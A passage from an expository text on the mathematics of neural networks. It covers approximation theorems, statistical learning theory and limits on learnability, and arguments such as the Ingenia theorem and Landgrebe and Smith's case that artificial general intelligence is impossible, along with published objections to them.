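Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Cybenko already suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The growth isn't specific to the bump construction, because even a function whose rate of change is limited can rise in one cell and fall in the next, largely independently, so describing it takes roughly one number per cell.

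Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* states the corresponding lower bound for functions of n inputs whose first m derivatives stay within a fixed limit. A larger m means a smoother function. To bring the error below ε for all of these functions, a network needs at least a constant times (1/ε)^(n/m) units. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, (1/ε)^(n/m) is ten billion if m = 1 but only 100 if m = 5. The constant also varies with n and m, but smoothness makes a large difference.

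This bound assumes that the weights change gradually as the function changes. Without that assumption, the number of units can mean very little. Hutter describes a smooth activation function whose graph contains, one after another, a close match for every continuous function between 0 and 1. A single unit with this activation function can approximate any of them by shifting the graph. But training adjusts weights in small steps, and the matches for two similar functions may be far apart on the graph, so this method is useless in practice.

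### Barron's theorem, deep networks and transformers

The curse applies to the class of all continuous functions, so avoiding it requires a smaller class. Andrew Barron identified one in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993). Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves of different frequencies and directions. Barron multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the results to get a number C, which is large for functions that vary rapidly. He proved that if C is finite, some network with N units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/N on a ball of radius r. The bound on the typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whatever the number of inputs.

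The reason is similar to why an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A function in Barron's class is, in effect, an average over a huge population of simple units. The average of N units drawn at random from this population misses the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Hutter adds that one can build such a network unit by unit without changing the earlier units' weights.

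For example, a smooth bell-shaped function of ten inputs might have height 1 at the centre of the ball and about 0.01 at its edge, three standard deviations away. Barron's bound on the mean squared error is then 360/N, so 36,000 units are enough for a typical error of 0.1. Doubling the number of inputs to twenty doubles this to 72,000 units, but it squares the number of cells in the bump construction.

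The theorem limits only the average error, though, so the error on a particular input could be much larger. For some functions, C itself grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. Nobody can calculate C for "is this a good reply?", so the theorem shows that a network of practical size can approximate some tasks with many inputs, but not whether this is one of them.

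Hornik and colleagues' theorem also covers networks with several hidden layers. Later work showed that networks with a limited number of units per layer are universal too, if they can have any number of layers. *Extending Universal Approximation Guarantees* (Durvasula, 2022) summarises this work.

Depth can also save units. Consider the "tent" function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Two units with the activation function max(0, t) can compute it. Each time the tent function is applied to its own output, the number of teeth doubles, so ten layers of two units produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes at least 1,023 units instead of 20. Matus Telgarsky proved much more general results of this kind in *Benefits of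 Depth in Neural Networks* (2016). Depth greatly reduces the number of units needed for some functions, but these results don't remove the curse for all continuous functions.

Chatbots run on transformers, networks that process a sequence of words or parts of words together. *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) proves that transformers can approximate any continuous function between sequences of the same fixed length, on a closed and bounded region. The network must be given each item's position, since otherwise it cannot tell two orderings apart. The theorem bounds an average error, and the construction in its proof needs a number of layers that grows exponentially with sequence length.

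### "Networks can learn any function from data"

This popular summary contains three claims that the theorems don't support. The first is that networks can learn the function. The theorems prove that an approximating network exists, but not that training will find it. The literature has sometimes blurred this distinction. Hornik (1991) wrote in an abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the paper is about approximation. Dogra (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Mathematics*, calls the missing result a "universal convergence theorem" and a "moonshot". It would specify when a problem that is solvable in principle is also tractable in practice.

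Cybenko's theorem also doesn't show that data are enough to approximate the target, because it involves no data. The designer of the bump network uses the value of f at the centre of every cell, whereas a developer has only the examples that happen to be available. In a related theorem about examples, Hornik and colleagues proved that for any 1,000 different inputs with any outputs, some network with 1,000 hidden units reproduces every output exactly. If a manager at the kitchen company marks 1,000 different replies, a network of this size can match all her marks, even if she chose them by tossing a coin.

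Far fewer units may be enough. Hutter calculates that 360 units can correctly classify all 70,000 pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The underlying theorem requires only that the pictures don't line up in certain special ways, and it holds for any labels, even random ones. A perfect fit to the examples is therefore no evidence that the network has learned a pattern that extends to new pictures.

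The third claim is that the theorems cover any function. Even on a broad reading of "any", the function must be fixed, so that each input has one correct output. Hornik and colleagues made this explicit in 1989, when they attributed any failure of networks in practice to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. The objection that human behaviour supplies no stable function is therefore about whether this condition is met, and does not affect the proof.

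If the relationship is partly random but the probabilities are stable, a developer can have the network approximate the probabilities instead. When 60% of managers would approve a reply, the network's target can be 0.6. Sutherland's notes describe a more ambitious example, a network that predicts the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Such a network exists if the human's response is a function of the text, or if the developer settles for predicting the response's probabilities. Sutherland adds that the network would be very large, and that a very big decision tree (a long list of nested yes-or-no questions) could do the same. Universality is thus common among learning methods and can't explain why neural networks in particular have succeeded.

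The theorems also require a bounded region, which the 128,000-byte limit supplies here. They guarantee nothing outside that region. For example, the bump network for x² outputs about 0 at x = 2, where the correct value is 4.

### Whether real tasks are continuous

Continuity is easy to satisfy for text. There are finitely many texts of up to 128,000 bytes, and a computer can store each as a separate point. Some continuous function passes through any set of values at finitely many separate points, so any function on these texts has a continuous extension. But having finitely many texts doesn't usefully limit the computation required, because their number has more than 300,000 digits. Continuity also doesn't mean that similar texts have similar answers, since adding the word "not" to an instruction can change the answer completely.

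Durvasula argues that noise makes real tasks continuous when their inputs vary smoothly, as weights and temperatures do. Suppose a parcel's true weight equals the reading on the company's scales plus a random error of up to 10 grams either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. The correct postage jumps from £4 to £7 at a true weight of 2 kg, but the average correct postage for a given reading rises steadily. At a reading of 1.995 kg, there is a 25% chance that the parcel is over the limit, so the average is £4.75. The average is £5.50 at a reading of 2 kg and reaches £7 at 2.01 kg.

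Durvasula's theorem generalises this. An outcome L depends on the observed input X and on noise R that is independent of X. The task is to predict the average of f(L) for each value x of X, where f is bounded but may jump as wildly as one likes. The theorem has two versions:

- If L takes separate values, a small change in x, with the noise held fixed, must almost never change L.
- If L varies continuously, a small change in x must almost always change L only slightly, and L must never become too concentrated. More exactly, its probability density must stay below a fixed limit for every x.

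Under either condition, the average of f(L) is a continuous function of x, and the approximation theorems apply to it.

The limit on concentration is necessary. Let R be a random number between 0 and 1, and let f(L) be the fractional part of L, its distance down to the next whole number, so that f(2.3) = 0.3 and f(−0.1) = 0.9. If L = X + R, the average of f(L) is 0.5 for every x. If L = X × R, L concentrates near 0 as x approaches 0, and the average of f(L) jumps at x = 0. The average is 0.995 at x = −0.01 and 0.005 at x = 0.01.

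Durvasula applies the theorem to a matching market, such as the one that assigns doctors to American hospitals. Each participant has a list of features and ranks the participants on the other side. A small change in one participant's features seldom alters anyone's ranking, so it seldom alters the match. The theorem shows that the average of any bounded function of that participant's match is continuous in those features. The method's main attraction is that the proof needs very little information about how the other participants' features and preferences arise.

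The theorem's proof finds a suitable range of x for each set of outcomes but then uses one range for all of them, which leaves a gap when L varies continuously. A standard argument repairs the result for any single f. The assumptions are a bigger problem. The paper's title refers to a justification for "real-world learning tasks", but the paper checks only one model market, in which a known algorithm determines the outcome. The paper also assumes that the input and the outcome have fixed joint probabilities, and anyone who denies that human behaviour has a stable distribution will reject this.

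The noise must also come between what the network receives and what determines the answer. If the scales were perfect, the postage would still jump at 2 kg. The theorem proves that the average answer is continuous, but the developer may not want the average. No parcel costs the average postage of £5.50, and the average of two good replies to a customer is usually not a reply. A continuous function can also be very steep. Durvasula gives no limit on steepness, and without one there is no limit on the number of cells.

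### Functions without formulas

None of these conditions requires f to have a formula. The bump construction uses only the values of f at the centres of the cells. The theorem even covers functions that no program can compute. For example, number all computer programs that run without input as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let f(1/k) be 1/k if program k halts and 0 if it runs forever, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and set f(0) = 0. This function is continuous, so for every tolerance some network approximates it.

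At a tolerance of 0.1, only the first ten programs matter, because every later value is below 0.1. Each of the ten either halts or does not, which leaves 1,024 possible cases, and there is a suitable network for each. The same reasoning works at any tolerance, so a suitable network always exists. But no program can produce one for every tolerance. Such a program could be used to decide whether program k halts, by asking for a tolerance of 1/(2k) and checking whether the network's output at 1/k is above 1/(2k), and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every k.

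Sutherland cites a theorem that uses a program's running time to limit the size of the network needed to compute the same function, when the function's inputs and output are yes-or-no values. If a program computes such a function in at most T steps, some network of a size at most proportional to T² computes it exactly. A task that takes a million steps thus needs a network on the order of a trillion units at most. The defenders of neural networks are right that the lack of a formula doesn't prevent a network from representing a target. If the managers' verdicts on replies form a function, some network can represent it, even though no manager can define a good reply.

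## What can be learned from examples

Even if some network computes the managers' verdicts on replies, the kitchen company still has to find it using only old, marked replies. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics for this problem. A learner, in this theory, is any procedure that turns examples into a rule for new cases, and the theorems concern how often that rule will be wrong.

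### Where the errors come from

Suppose the company wants to predict whether a manager will approve a reply. It picks replies at random, shows each to a randomly chosen manager, and records the verdict. It then trains a network to minimize the average error on this sample. The company cares about the *population error*, the average error over all the replies it will ever handle, but it has only the sample to work with.

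Some of the error is unavoidable. Suppose managers all agree on half of the replies and split 60 to 40 on the other half. The best predictor always predicts the majority verdict. It gets 40% of the verdicts wrong on the disputed replies and none wrong on the rest, so its error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. More data cannot reduce this error, because two managers can give opposite verdicts on the same reply.

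Maier and colleagues set out the standard way to divide the remaining error into three parts. With invented figures, it looks like this:

| Predictor | Population error | Increase | Name of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor of any kind | 0.20 | | |
| Best network of the chosen size and design | 0.21 | 0.01 | Approximation error |
| Network that fits the sample best | 0.24 | 0.03 | Estimation error |
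| Network that training actually produces | 0.25 | 0.01 | Optimisation error |

The universal approximation theorems apply only to the approximation error, which a larger network can reduce. Enlarging the company's network would reduce its total error by at most 0.01. More examples would reduce the estimation error, and better training would reduce the optimisation error.

The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three parts can be. The network that fits the sample best has often learned patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. Stopping training early can produce a network that fits the sample less well but has a lower population error, say 0.23 instead of 0.24, which makes the optimisation error −0.01. Developers often stop early for this reason. The sum of the three parts still can't be negative, so it remains true that a trained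 network almost never reaches the lowest possible error.

Estimation error arises because a learner chooses among many rules. Testing one fixed rule on 1,000 examples usually estimates its population error to within about 0.03. Suppose instead that a learner has ten examples and 1,024 rules that all answer by tossing a coin. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. If the learner picks that rule, it will still be wrong half the time on new cases.

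Under a standard bound, if a learner chooses among M rules using n independent examples, then with 99% probability every rule's error on the sample is within √(ln(200M)/(2n)) of its population error. A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2^32,000 different rules. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.05 for all of them once n reaches about 4.4 million. This is a worst-case figure, and networks often need far fewer examples in practice.

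### A data distribution is enough

This theory requires a data distribution from which the examples and the later cases both come, but it does not require a target function. For each input x there is some probability that the answer is "yes", and the best predictor answers "yes" when this probability is at least one half. If every input has a single correct answer, all the probabilities are 0 or 1, but the theory works equally well when they are not.

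A target can therefore have several acceptable answers. The company can count any good reply to the message about the cracked kettle as a success, or it can train a network to predict how likely its staff are to write each one. The theory also allows for disagreement among managers, though the company still has to choose whose judgment to use.

In *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), Charles Stone proved that, with enough examples, a simple learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, whatever the data distribution. The learner classifies a new case by taking the most common label among the k most similar examples. As the number of examples n grows, k must also grow, but more slowly than n. If k is √n, for instance, the learner uses 100 of 10,000 examples and 1,000 of a million. Using more examples averages out disagreement among their labels, and because k grows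 more slowly than n, those examples also become more similar to the new case.

Statisticians call this property *universal consistency*. Stone's theorem applies when each input is a list of a fixed number of measurements, and it doesn't require the target to have a formula or be continuous. András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved in 1993 that neural networks with one hidden layer are also universally consistent, if the network grows at a suitable rate with the sample and training finds the best fit. Both theorems assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, which Landgrebe and Smith deny for human behaviour.

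### Why no sample size is always enough

Stone's theorem guarantees eventual success, but it doesn't specify how many replies the company must collect. Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no theorem this general could. For any learner and any list of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some data distribution makes the learner's avoidable error exceed the corresponding number on the list at infinitely many sample sizes. The distribution stays the same as the sample grows, so a universally consistent learner still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

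Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of reply, and the verdict on one kind has nothing to do with the verdict on any other. A learner with 1,000 examples has seen at most 0.1% of the kinds. Averaged over all possible patterns of verdicts, it misjudges half of the kinds it hasn't seen, so its average error is at least 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995. The learner must therefore do at least that badly on some pattern, even though a list of a million verdicts would predict that pattern perfectly.

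The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s, compare learners by this average. Say the company describes each reply by whether it apologises, cites the policy and gives a date. That makes eight kinds of reply. A manager has judged five of them, which leaves eight possible patterns of verdicts on the other three. Averaged over those eight patterns, any learner's predictions for the three are right half the time, so a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the examples suggest does as well as any other.

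The average treats every pattern as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that judged cases carry no information about unjudged ones. Nobody who trains a network believes this about their task, but the theorems still show that data alone can't justify a prediction and that every successful learner relies on some assumption about how cases are related. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others its *inductive bias*.

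Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), object to the sceptical conclusion that all learning methods are equally unjustified, because it assumes that a learning method receives only data. Many standard methods also need a model, a set of candidate rules the user considers suitable for the task. Learning theory can then guarantee that, with enough data, the method does nearly as well as the best rule in the model. In the invented figures, the theory can justify expecting more data and better training to bring the error from 0.25 towards 0.21. It can't guarantee that 0.21 is close to 0.20, which depends on whether the user chose a model that suits the task.

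### Functions that are easy to represent and hard to learn

A suitable network can exist, and even be small, when there is no practical way to learn it from examples. The bump construction, for instance, cuts the cube with ten inputs into 9,765,625 cells. Suppose f is 0 everywhere except in one cell, where it rises to 1 at the centre. A network with 31 units can compute such a function. Three units make a tent for each input, and one more unit switches on only where all ten tents are close to their peaks. But a million examples drawn uniformly at random from the cube have a 90% chance of missing that cell. The value of f is then 0 in every example, so the learner can't distinguish f from a function that is 0 everywhere.

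In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021), Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender studied classes of functions that neural networks approximate at a fast rate as the number of weights grows. They proved that no method that works from a function's values at sample points can match that rate for these classes. The number of samples needed for a small worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

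These limits arise because the target is known only to belong to a class that includes functions with narrow spikes. Vagueness and noise play no part, since the target is assumed to be a fixed function and the samples exact. The limits on average error are milder. In the example, missing the spike adds less than a millionth to the average error when inputs are spread evenly over the cube. The miss would still matter to a carmaker if the cell containing the spike were the one in which a child runs into the road.

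In other cases, the examples contain enough information, but training can't use it. In one version of the subset parity problem, each input is a row of 100 zeros and ones, and the answer is whether an odd number of ones appears in certain hidden positions. A small network can compute the answer, and if the data has no errors, about 110 random examples are usually enough to find the hidden positions by solving a system of equations. Yet *The subset parity learning problem* describes a proof that learning by gradients, which developers use to train nearly all networks, can't solve the problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

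Gradient training works by small improvements, and here there are almost none to find. If a learner guesses the wrong set of positions, its answers are right for exactly half of all inputs, even if only one position is wrong, so a near miss scores no better than any other wrong guess. There are about 10³⁰ sets to try. Solving equations works because it correctly assumes that the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even.

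A network can also be right about the examples and wrong about inputs very close to them. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved that this is unavoidable for certain yes-or-no targets, each paired with suitable data distributions. The developer first fixes the size of the network and then draws enough examples for training and testing. With high probability, three things are then true:

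- Some network of the chosen size fits the training examples perfectly and also gets every test example right.
- Every network of that size goes wrong on at least q of the examples when somebody adds a certain tiny change to them. The same change works for all q and affects at most two of the input numbers.
- A network of a different size gets all the examples right and is also right about everything in a small neighbourhood of each.

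The successful network in the proof relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but that a tiny change can disturb. More data of the same kind does not help, because the stable network must get larger as the dataset does.

These targets have exact mathematical definitions, so the instability doesn't come from a lack of formulas. The theorem applies to particular families of functions, and Bastounis and colleagues don't show that recognising pedestrians is among them. It also requires at least C[q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2) examples, where C is a constant and N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and q = 1, that is about 32,000 × C. With ten such layers it is about 10⁴⁵ × C, so unless C is extraordinarily small, the theorem cannot explain why deep networks in use today are unstable.

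A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for some standard training problems, a network close to the best possible exists, but no algorithm can compute one with probability above one half, even if it makes random choices.

### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious claim of this kind is about human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proven mathematically that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by learning from data. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation.

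Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, encoded as n zeros and ones, with something a human might do in it. Several behaviours may be appropriate in each situation, and they form the set B_s within the set B of all possible behaviours. She must find a program A, no longer than K, that picks an appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance:

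Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

|B_s| is the number of appropriate behaviours, which is the same in every situation under this definition, and |B| is the number of all behaviours. If 100 of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the situation length n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of 10.0001% is enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success also shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

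Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer whose data contain no errors, who may use any learning method, present or future, and for whom a suitable program is sure to exist. They reason that if the problem is intractable under these conditions, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time, the engineer's real task must be at least as hard.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string x of n bits with a one-bit answer y. One of two things is guaranteed to be true, and the task is to determine which. Either an efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, that limit exceeds 1/2 by about one in three billion. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable under standard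 but unproven assumptions about computation.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that solved her problem. Anyone could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as the appropriate behaviour. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that is noticeably better than chance. If no program of that size beats chance, the test will show that too. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's theorem rules out, so no such method exists.

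Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the near future will fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and can only be a "decoy". Engineers can't avoid this by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because joining the parts would amount to a fast method for the whole. In a list of traps for researchers who use AI systems, Van Rooij and Guest also call the systems decoys and say they "cannot scale".

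### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can handle any distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that these distributions have no connection to people. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

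One objection to the proof that human-like behaviour cannot feasibly be learned from examples is that it would also rule out tasks known to be learnable, so something in it must be wrong. Every step stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to train and test image classifiers. The proof would then show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, which networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

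On Guerzhoy's reading, the proof shows that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. The ideal conditions don't make this a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than a real engineer's in some respects, but harder in that the definition requires her to cope with every distribution instead of just one.

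The closest van Rooij comes to answering the objection is in a social-media post that predates it, which Guerzhoy cites. Like the paper, the post emphasises that D must allow efficient sampling. This restriction excludes some artificial cases, and human behaviour plausibly satisfies it if brains are efficient computers. But it still admits distributions unlike anything people do, such as one in which the answers come from a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random. Human behaviour could therefore belong to a class with some unlearnable members and still be learnable.

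Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so part of their behaviour is unlearnable. He replies that people would need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easy if the data include their intermediate steps. If the data leave the steps out, the problem becomes artificial. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has scrambled with a secret random key, but a system can be useful or human-like without doing so. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

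The low standard is also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions about existing systems. If a behaviour is a written reply of 100 characters, almost every possible reply is gibberish, so a random one has practically no chance of being sensible. A chatbot that answers one message in a thousand sensibly already does far better than chance. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so such a chatbot doesn't refute it, and it can't show that any particular chatbot fails on messages of ordinary length.

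Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim of a proof. It doesn't show that human-like behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim that it does. The objection has since appeared in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the theorem.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the case in a wider survey of reasons for doubting that language models can reach human level. He sorts them by the obstacle they allege:

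| Alleged obstacle | Example in the survey |
|---|---|
| No program can do the task | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof |
| A program could do it, but only in an infeasible amount of time | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out which facts a change affects |
| A feasible program exists, but a model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that models trained on text lack a model of the world |
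| The model can't represent the task | The comparison of language models with tables of word sequences |
| The task isn't computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

He finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learning, even when they seem to claim something stronger. This is partly because the approximation theorems show that networks can represent so much. Someone who believes that a model lacks an ability therefore usually has to argue that training won't produce it.

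Guerzhoy puts the Ingenia theorem in the category about data, but its proof is about computing time. If a perfect program of 1,000 bits exists in Perfect-vs-Chance, about 7,000 examples are enough to make it 99% certain that any program of that length which fits them all is wrong in at most 10% of new cases. The difficulty is finding a program that fits them all among roughly 10³⁰¹ candidates.

Guerzhoy also argues that people who accept a physical account of the mind should hesitate to call producing human-level language intractable. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that speak, so either the task was feasible or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a fair challenge to the view that no physical process could feasibly do it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that learning from recorded behaviour is infeasible, since evolution didn't work by copying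 recorded human conversations.

### Regularity in place of a formula

A formula for the target is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning it from examples. Networks learn to recognise cats from ImageNet, which has no formula for a cat, because the photographs have regularities that the networks are suited to finding. Subset parity has a one-line formula, but networks trained by gradient descent can't learn it when the hidden set is large, because the gradients contain almost no information about which set it is.

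Image networks are an example of such preparation. Suppose a layer turns a picture of 28 × 28 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output may depend on every pixel in its own way, the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional network instead applies the same small set of weights, perhaps 3 × 3, at every position, so it has only nine weights to learn. This assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a useful pattern in one corner is also useful in another. Both assumptions are true of photographs. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would lose no information, but it would make the assumptions false, and the network would lose its advantage.

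*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) shows how the target affects what a network can learn from examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on 50,000 small pictures, then trained it again after replacing all the labels with random ones. It fitted both sets of labels perfectly. It classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly after training on the true labels, but only about 10% after training on the random ones, which is chance for ten categories. Only the labels differed, so the network's success on new pictures came from the regular relationship between pictures and their true labels.

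The kitchen company can succeed only if the managers' verdicts vary with the content of the replies in a way that holds across customers, and the network tends to learn rules of that kind. Neither condition follows from the theorems. The company can get evidence about both by comparing the network's predictions with the managers' verdicts on replies left out of its training.

A learner can also find a regularity other than the intended one. Maier and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in natural surroundings. It associated leaves with insects, and it failed when the insects appeared against unusual backgrounds. Networks tend to learn simple features, which helps when the simple feature is the one that matters. But where leaves and insects always occur together, the examples don't determine which of them the label refers to, and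 testing on new pictures from the same source won't reveal the mistake.

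## The argument that some targets cannot be modelled mathematically

A regularity that a network finds in its examples is useful only while it lasts. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human behaviour as a whole lacks the lasting regularities a machine would need. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that copes with the human world about as well as people do, will never exist. If they are right, the kitchen company could train an assistant to answer questions about deliveries, but could not train one to reply well to every message a customer might write.

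### From conversation to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody can build a mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue. In their view, computers can only run such models, so no program can converse as people do. An AGI would need that ability, so they conclude that AGI is impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, and they give three reasons for it. First, conversation fits no known type of mathematical model. Second, it varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples. Third, speakers leave much of their meaning unstated, so a recording lacks the interpretations a learner would need. One of their examples is "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." A reader can't tell from the words alone whether a fish or an angler died.

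In support of the first reason, Landgrebe and Smith review the standard models of processes that unfold over time. Many of these assume the Markov property, meaning the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose Mary makes a remark in round 7 of a conversation with Jack. It reminds him of something from round 3, and then of an experience he has never told her about. His answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such answers "erratic" and compare them to radioactive decay.

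The example shows that a model given only the last remark will fail. But a model can take the whole conversation as input, as today's chatbots do up to a length limit. Jack's private memory is a harder problem because it appears nowhere in the text. Still, Jack's partner has to answer him, not predict him, and Mary could not have predicted him either. The comparison with radioactive decay also weakens the argument, because nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, yet physicists know the probabilities well enough to date rocks.

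Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument from conversation to the whole mind. A second edition followed in 2025. In simplified form, the premises are:

- An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
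- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. "Complex" has a special meaning here, and *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) explains the seven marks of a complex system that the book lists.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system's boundaries shift, and kinds of parts and interactions come and go |
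| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts play different roles, as molecules do in a cell, and may change roles |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
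| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start may lead to large differences later |

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They hold that every machine is a logic system.

Landgrebe and Smith call something technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, and physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Their main claim is about mathematical impossibility, which they illustrate with a program that solves the halting problem.

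Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the mind is non-physical. In October 2026, they discussed the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call this an unproven conjecture, but their main objection is practical. A simulation needs the system's equations and its starting state. For a brain, that would mean the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings the brain exchanges energy and information with. They accept that a computer could run such a model but deny that anyone could ever obtain it.

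### Ergodicity and the changing distribution

The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. In an *ergodic process*, the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. For example, one person who rolls a fair die 6,000 times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do 6,000 people who each roll it once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average over one run never settles.

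Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average over all possible players grows by 5% per round. But a player who starts with £100 and plays two rounds ends with £225, £90, £90 or £36, all equally likely. The average is £110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses.

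Over a long run, a player wins about as often as she loses. Her typical growth factor per round is therefore √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52p left. About 86% of players have lost money, and a few players with enormous winnings account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning, whose guarantees assume that the training examples and the cases the system meets later come from the same distribution. If the process is non-ergodic, they argue, the distribution in use will differ from the one in training, so low test error does not guarantee low error in use. They hold that human intelligence and the surroundings in which people use it are always non-ergodic.

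In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer people who cite the universal approximation theorems by pointing to three restrictions. The theorems don't show that training will find a suitable network, they cover only fixed functions on bounded regions, and they assume that the target is a stable mapping. Landgrebe and Smith add that complex systems have open and shifting domains, and they deny that human behaviour provides a stable mapping.

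They concede that the theorem shows that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", so neither side needs to argue about whether a large enough network could represent the target, if one exists.

The point about training is correct, but it applies equally to tasks that networks have learned well, such as recognising cats. The other two restrictions are both about the possibility that the target changes. Developers can sometimes deal with this by adding to the input. For example, the right answer to "Can I return this pan?" changes whenever the kitchen company changes its returns policy, so it is not a stable function of the question alone, but it may be a stable function of the question and the current policy, which the company can include in the assistant's instructions.

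This only helps with changes that somebody notices and can describe. Landgrebe and Smith list biography, mood, social standing and the length of a pause among the things that affect what a remark means in dialogue. No company could supply all of these, but human staff who answer letters don't have them either and still write good replies.

### From non-ergodic to unlearnable

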